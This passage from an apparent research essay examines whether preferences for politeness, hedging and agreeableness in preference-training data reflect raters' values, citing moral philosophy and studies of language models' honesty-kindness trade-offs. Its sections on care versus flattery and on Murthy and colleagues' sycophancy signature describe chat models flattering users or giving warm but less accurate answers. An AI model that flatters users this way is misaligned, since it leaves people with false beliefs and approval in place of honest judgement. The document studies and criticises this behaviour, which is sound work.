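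Collecting more answers can't compensate for too few training runs. Two models trained on identical choices can end up with different opinions because of their random seeds. Suppose this makes support vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, which is larger than the shift the researcher is looking for. With a million answers from each model, the researcher could measure that difference precisely but still couldn't tell whether the raters or the seeds had caused it.

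With that much variation, detecting a 4-point shift would take about 10 runs for each set of choices, even with unlimited answers. If the standard deviation were only 1 point, three runs would be enough. Fulay and colleagues trained each of their truth-based reward models on five splits of the data, which gives some idea of how much results vary between runs. The researcher could start with the coin-flip runs and use their spread to decide how many more runs to pay for.

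## Are preferences for agreeableness, hedging and politeness values themselves?

Researchers who control for style treat a preference for courteous answers as something to remove before they look for raters' values. By the definitions used here, a rater who prefers courteous answers on both sides of the immigration debate has only a surface bias. But the rater may prefer courtesy because they believe people deserve it even when they are wrong, which is a moral view about how to treat people, though not about immigration.

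### The case that manners are part of morality

Buss (1999), in *Appearing Respectful*, argues that treating people with respect requires both taking their interests and goals into account, which Buss calls acknowledging them indirectly, and showing them directly that they deserve this consideration. Buss thinks politeness is the only way to show this directly. Even telling people "You are worthy of respect" would just be an odd substitute for saying "please" and "thank you".

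To support this, Buss imagines a community in which nobody violates anyone's rights or fears that others will. A member could still examine their fingernails whenever someone tried to talk to them. Buss argues that they would fail to treat that person with respect, even though they obstruct none of the person's goals. Similarly, a colleague who reads an expert's papers but rolls their eyes whenever the expert speaks hasn't fully acknowledged the expertise.

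In the immigration example, one rater rejected the short answer because it seemed curt. If the rater thought the answer was dismissive of the user, Buss would count the objection as a moral one. The rater could make the same objection to a curt answer in favour of immigration.

Calhoun (2000), in *The Virtue of Civility*, notes that moral philosophers rarely list civility among the virtues. Love (2017), in *Civility*, describes Calhoun's view that civility means displaying respect, tolerance or consideration. In one of Calhoun's examples, a person carefully walks around a neighbour's lawn while sarcastically promising not to step on the precious grass, and so respects the neighbour's wishes without being civil. A display works only if the other person understands it, so civility depends on a society's shared signs of respect. A rater who asks whether a user will feel respected is asking a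 moral question, even though the signs may be arbitrary.

Early Confucians gave manners a more central place. They were committed to *li*, usually translated as "ritual", which Olberding (2015), in *It's Not Them, It's You*, renders as manners and etiquette. It covered greetings, meals and receiving gifts as well as funerals and court ceremonies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confucius*, Confucius condemns ritual without reverence in sayings attributed to him, and in one text he prefers too much reverence to too much ritual. By that standard, a rater who rewards "Great question!" without caring whether the answer takes the question seriously is rewarding ritual without reverence.

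For Buss, respect means treating people in a certain way because they have dignity, and it is far from clear that a chat model can act for that reason. But a rater can value courteous answers without settling that question. Users may feel slighted by a contemptuous answer whatever produced it. Buss also argues that everyday courtesies teach people to see one another as having dignity, and a rater might not want chatbots to weaken that habit.

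### When courtesy replaces something more important

Rousseau complained that polite conventions made people impossible to read, hiding them behind a "uniform and deceitful veil of civility", as Olberding quotes him. Others in the 18th century were scandalised by Lord Chesterfield's letters to his son, which seemed to teach charm as a way to get ahead. Olberding doesn't think this history is a good reason to ignore manners, and notes that praise for rustic honesty came mostly from people privileged enough to romanticise it. But Rousseau's complaint fits chat models quite well, because a friendly tone can make it hard to tell whether an answer is a judgement or a pleasantry.

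In The American Prospect (2001), Randall Kennedy objects to civility on political grounds. He argues that its advocates get upset about coarse language but not about homelessness, and that even Stephen Carter, the best of them, focuses more on the conduct of people with little power than on that of the powerful. When conservatives attack a liberal judge, Kennedy wants liberals to explain why the criticism is wrong instead of complaining about its manner. Raters who share the preference Kennedy criticizes might teach a model not to call a policy cruel even when it is.

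Buss accepts that manners can be harmful. Under one Indian caste code, Brahmins had to humiliate Untouchables, who had to call themselves dogs when addressing Brahmins. Buss calls this a code of bad manners because it stopped people from acknowledging one another's dignity. Even good manners can keep people from helping. In one of Buss's examples, a stranger at a job interview has sneezed something onto his collar, and many people would be too polite to tell him. Buss thinks a person's interests usually matter more than politeness when the two conflict. A rater who agrees should prefer a blunt correction to a gentle answer that leaves a user with a false belief about a visa deadline.

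A rater's judgement about tone can also include a judgement about the issue. Calhoun argues, as Love explains it, that people need not respond civilly to a view once their society has settled that it is intolerable. A rater who follows this rule has to decide whether a proposal to end all immigration is still open to debate before judging how politely an answer should treat it. Love objects that societies sometimes settle questions wrongly, and that permitting incivility makes such mistakes harder to correct. She instead defines civility as disputing ideas in a way that respects the people who hold them. By that definition, an answer can flatly reject a position and still be civil.

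The choice of words for groups of people raises a similar problem. A rater may prefer "undocumented" to "illegal" out of courtesy to migrants, but the word also suggests a side in the immigration debate. *The Etiquette of Equality* compares disputes over offence to subordinated groups with disputes over etiquette. It argues that rules of etiquette can help people express morally appropriate attitudes, but also gives reasons to be ambivalent about their growing importance.

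### Care or flattery

Suppose a user tells their brother not to come for Christmas because of his views on immigration, and then asks whether this was right. One answer reads, "It makes sense that you want a break from these arguments. But you say you miss him, so you could invite him and agree to leave politics out of it." Another reads, "You did exactly the right thing, and it took real courage."

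Both answers are agreeable, but only the first addresses what the user might lose. If the brother asked about the same quarrel, a flattering model would praise him too, while a caring one could give him much the same advice it gave his sibling. A rater who values care should therefore accept some disagreement with the user, unlike one who merely likes agreement.

Early Confucian texts condemn people who make themselves agreeable in the wrong way, whom translators call "village worthies". A writer on the Chinese philosophy blog Warp, Weft, and Way suggests that the *Analects* treats them as hypocrites who appear good without being good. The philosopher Mencius also criticises them for not aspiring to improve. A flattering chat model has a similar effect on its users, who get approval without any reason to change.

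### Doubt, respect for disagreement or evasion

Hedging is harder to classify. Suppose a user asks whether lower immigration would reduce rents in their city. The reply "Probably a little, but less if the city's builders rely on immigrant workers" gives a likely answer and a reason it could change. The reply "Housing is a complex issue with many perspectives" would fit any question about housing.

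The first answer expresses calibrated doubt, meaning its confidence matches the evidence. A rater who values calibration should reward hedges on uncertain questions and penalise them on settled ones. A rater who likes hedges equally on both probably just prefers answers that sound cautious. InstructGPT's habit of hedging on simple questions suggests that its training didn't reliably teach it when to hedge.

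Hedging can also show respect for disagreement. If a user asks whether their country should admit fewer people, an answer might explain that people who expect the same effects on rents still disagree because they weigh the interests of residents and newcomers differently. A rater may prefer this to a verdict because they think a company's chatbot shouldn't tell millions of people what to believe about immigration. That could partly explain why PRISM's raters preferred neutral answers.

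A preference for neutral answers about immigration is a view about what part chat models should play in politics. It isn't a rater value as defined here, because it isn't a view on immigration itself, but calling it a surface bias would be misleading, because it concerns more than wording. If it makes a model more neutral, the model's opinion distribution has changed in the way the raters wanted.

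### Respect or convention

Convention determines the particular forms politeness takes. In an example Buss borrows from Hume, a Spanish host leaves the house before a guest to show that the guest is now its master, while hosts elsewhere go last to show deference. Both gestures express regard for the guest.

A user who demands to know why the government won't just shut the border might get this reply: "That would also keep out nurses your hospital needs. You're right that the waiting lists are too long, though, and there are other ways to shorten them." Another reply might be: "Thank you for your wonderful question! I'd be delighted to help. This is a common misconception among people who haven't studied the subject."

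The second reply has more polite phrases but shows less respect. A researcher who measures politeness by counting phrases such as "thank you" would rank the replies in the wrong order, and controlling for that count would leave the raters' preference for respect in the data. Comparing raters from different countries could help test whether they value respect itself. If they do, they should accept an unfamiliar form of politeness once they understand what it means.

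Following a convention may have moral weight. According to *Doing What's Done* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the philosopher Laura Valentini argues that observing social conventions shows respect for the agency of the people one deals with. So a rater's preference for conventional phrases isn't necessarily shallow, provided it comes from more than habit.

### Politeness as a trade-off

A remark about a friend's bad cake can involve agreeableness, hedging and politeness at once. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, used such scenes to estimate how language models balance honesty and kindness. In one scene, someone who knows a lot about baking privately rates a cake from one to five stars, and its baker asks how it tasted. The language model chooses a reply from four descriptive words and their negations, such as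 "not amazing".

Murthy and colleagues then fitted a mathematical account of polite speech that Yoon and colleagues had developed for people in 2020. The speaker gives each possible remark $u$ about a cake worth $s$ stars a score:

$$U(u) = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,\log P(s \mid u) \;+\; \omega_{\text{soc}}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{stars} \mid u] \;+\; \omega_{\text{pre}}\,\log P(\varphi \mid u)$$

The first term rewards informing the listener, where $P(s \mid u)$ is the probability the listener assigns to the true rating after hearing the remark. The second rewards making the listener feel good, measured by the average number of stars they infer. The third rewards projecting the mix of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to convey, given by $\varphi$, which ranges from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure honesty. The three $\omega$s are the weights on these goals. The speaker chooses each remark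 with a probability proportional to $e^{\alpha U}$, so a larger $\alpha$ means choosing the best-scoring remark more consistently.

The next table uses invented numbers for a one-star cake and leaves out the third term. The last three columns give each remark's score for different weights on informing and on feelings.

| Remark | Listener's probability of one star | Average stars inferred | Weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Weights 0.4 and 0.6 | Weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
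|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 80% | 1.2 | **0.35** | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| "Not amazing" | 20% | 2.5 | 0.03 | **0.86** | 1.68 |
| "Good" | 2% | 4.0 | −0.75 | 0.84 | **2.42** |

As the speaker gives more weight to feelings, the best remark changes from the truth to a hedge and then to a white lie. The hedge scores slightly higher than the other remarks in the middle column because the speaker cares about both honesty and kindness, not because the speaker values hedging itself. Similarly, Yoon and colleagues found that people used more indirect remarks about bad work when they were trying to be both informative and kind.

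Murthy and colleagues also told models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback. The estimated weight on making an impression of kindness rose, but the weights on informing the listener and on the listener's feelings were both low. They propose this combination, which resembles flattery more than care, as a signature of sycophancy. They haven't yet checked it on models deliberately trained to be sycophantic, and acknowledge that it can be hard to estimate the weights of such a complex model reliably.

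### What preference training did to the trade-off

To follow the weights through training, Murthy and colleagues started with two models already trained to follow instructions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned each on the chosen answers in UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, then applied DPO or PPO. They tested all eight combinations at regular intervals during preference optimisation.

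The weights changed most in the first quarter of preference optimisation. Models trained on HH-RLHF, which used human raters, ended up giving more weight to feelings and less to informing than those trained on UltraFeedback, which used an AI judge. The difference in the weight on feelings was clearer under DPO, perhaps because the PPO runs all used the same reward model, which other researchers had trained on parts of both datasets.

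This is some evidence that preference data can change how a model balances honesty and kindness. It doesn't isolate the effect of human raters, because the datasets also differ in prompts and aims. HH-RLHF emphasises harmlessness, while UltraFeedback focuses on instruction following, truthfulness and honesty.

The starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset or the training method. Qwen consistently gave more weight to informing and less to making an impression than Llama did. This gap could come from pretraining or from the companies' own chat training. Christian and colleagues offer some evidence that pretraining can produce such differences. Besides the differences over love and freedom described earlier, they found that reward models built on Gemma ranked words about care higher than Llama-based ones did. So a model's preference for kind language doesn't necessarily come from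 its raters.

None of the scenes Murthy and colleagues used involved politics. A model can learn to give gentler feedback on a cake without changing the opinions it expresses about immigration, so their method would need new scenes to detect an effect on political opinions.

### Would raters stand by their choices?

Estimated weights describe what a rater or model chooses, but people sometimes wish they had chosen differently. A researcher could test for this by showing raters the patterns in their choices and letting them revise. For example, a rater might learn that they picked the warmer answer in 40 of 50 pairs, including 12 in which it was less accurate. The rater endorses the preference if they keep those choices because "that's how people should be spoken to," but not if they are surprised and change most of them.

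Some raters might revise their choices only because a researcher pointed something out. A control group should therefore review their choices without seeing any pattern, so that the researcher can compare how much each group revises.

Raters' existing explanations are a weaker form of this test. Most of the written reasons that Movva and colleagues sampled mentioned a feature that distinguished the two answers, so many raters seem to know what they are responding to. But a rater who can explain one choice may not endorse the pattern across fifty. They could truthfully report picking the friendlier answer and still wish, after seeing all their choices together, that they had paid more attention to the facts.

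A second test is whether the preference persists when the warmer answer is less accurate. Suppose a rater picks the warmer of two accurate answers 75% of the time, and the more accurate of two equally warm answers 90% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, warmth is then worth about 1.1 points and accuracy about 2.2. If the two effects add, the rater should choose a warm answer with an error over a cool, accurate one about 25% of the time.

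Warmth can still be a value for this rater even if accuracy usually wins. People often trade values against each other, and Buss expects politeness to give way to more serious interests. But giving something up for a preference doesn't prove that the preference is a value, since a person who craves flattery may do the same and regret it. Choosing a less accurate answer is also a deliberate trade only if the rater knows about the error. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most of the errors in assertive answers, so a rater could be giving up accuracy for confidence without realising it.

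A researcher could also test whether raters value courtesy towards people they disagree with. Supporters of immigration would compare two answers that make the same case for it, one that treats opponents as reasonable and one that mocks them. Opponents of immigration would compare two such answers arguing against it. Raters who reward courtesy towards users but prefer the mocking answer don't hold respect as a general value.

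A preference could pass all these tests and still be bad. A Brahmin who believed in the caste code might defend it on reflection and make sacrifices for it. The tests can show that raters hold a value, but a developer still has to decide whether to train a model on it.

### If an opinion began as a taste in style

Suppose a model came to support immigration only because raters liked warm answers, and warm answers happened to support immigration more often. This explanation could be used to cast doubt on the model's opinion, which philosophers call a debunking argument. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street argued that natural selection shaped people's moral attitudes by favouring those that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. She argued that if moral truths are independent of what anyone thinks, it would be a remarkable coincidence for this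 process to have led people to them.

Guy Kahane set out the general form of a debunking argument in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011): some process explains a belief, that process doesn't track the truth, and so the belief is unjustified. In the model's case, the raters' taste for warm answers explains its support for immigration, and that taste has no bearing on whether a country should admit more people. The raters' choices therefore give no reason to accept the opinion.

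If warmth alone determines whether a chat model agrees with a claim, its agreement is no reason to accept or reject the claim. Suppose a user is 50% confident in a claim about immigration and then learns that the model agrees with it. If the model would agree 70% of the time when the claim is true and 30% of the time when it is false, the user's confidence should rise to 70%. If warmth alone determines the answer, and the model would agree 80% of the time either way, the user's confidence should stay at 50%. A user who had already moved to 70% and then learned about the role of warmth should return to 50%, not 30%.

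Other evidence could still support the opinion, such as a good argument in the model's answer. Buss makes a related point about manners. They may have begun as a way for the powerful to control the weak, but people can still ask what manners mean now, and may find that they express respect.

The second premise can be challenged if raters' preference for warmth reflects real concern for people. Such concern seems relevant to how a country should treat migrants, so the process may not be completely unrelated to the truth. But if the base model had been warmer when opposing immigration, the same raters would have produced the opposite opinion, and their choices can't be evidence for both opinions.

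An opinion that a model got from raters' views on immigration isn't automatically better supported than one it got from their preference for warmth. Those views may come from upbringing or party loyalty, and Street's argument applies to moral attitudes in general. Anyone who dismisses the influence of warmth because it doesn't track moral truth needs some reason to think the raters' views do.

Kahane also points out that these arguments only work if there are objective moral facts that a process could fail to track. Street herself concluded that moral truth depends on people's attitudes. If so, whether people would accept the model's opinion after careful thought matters more than how the opinion got there. A developer who wants to defend the model's stance on immigration as one that people share would have to ask people what they think about it, because their clicks on warm answers don't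 show that.
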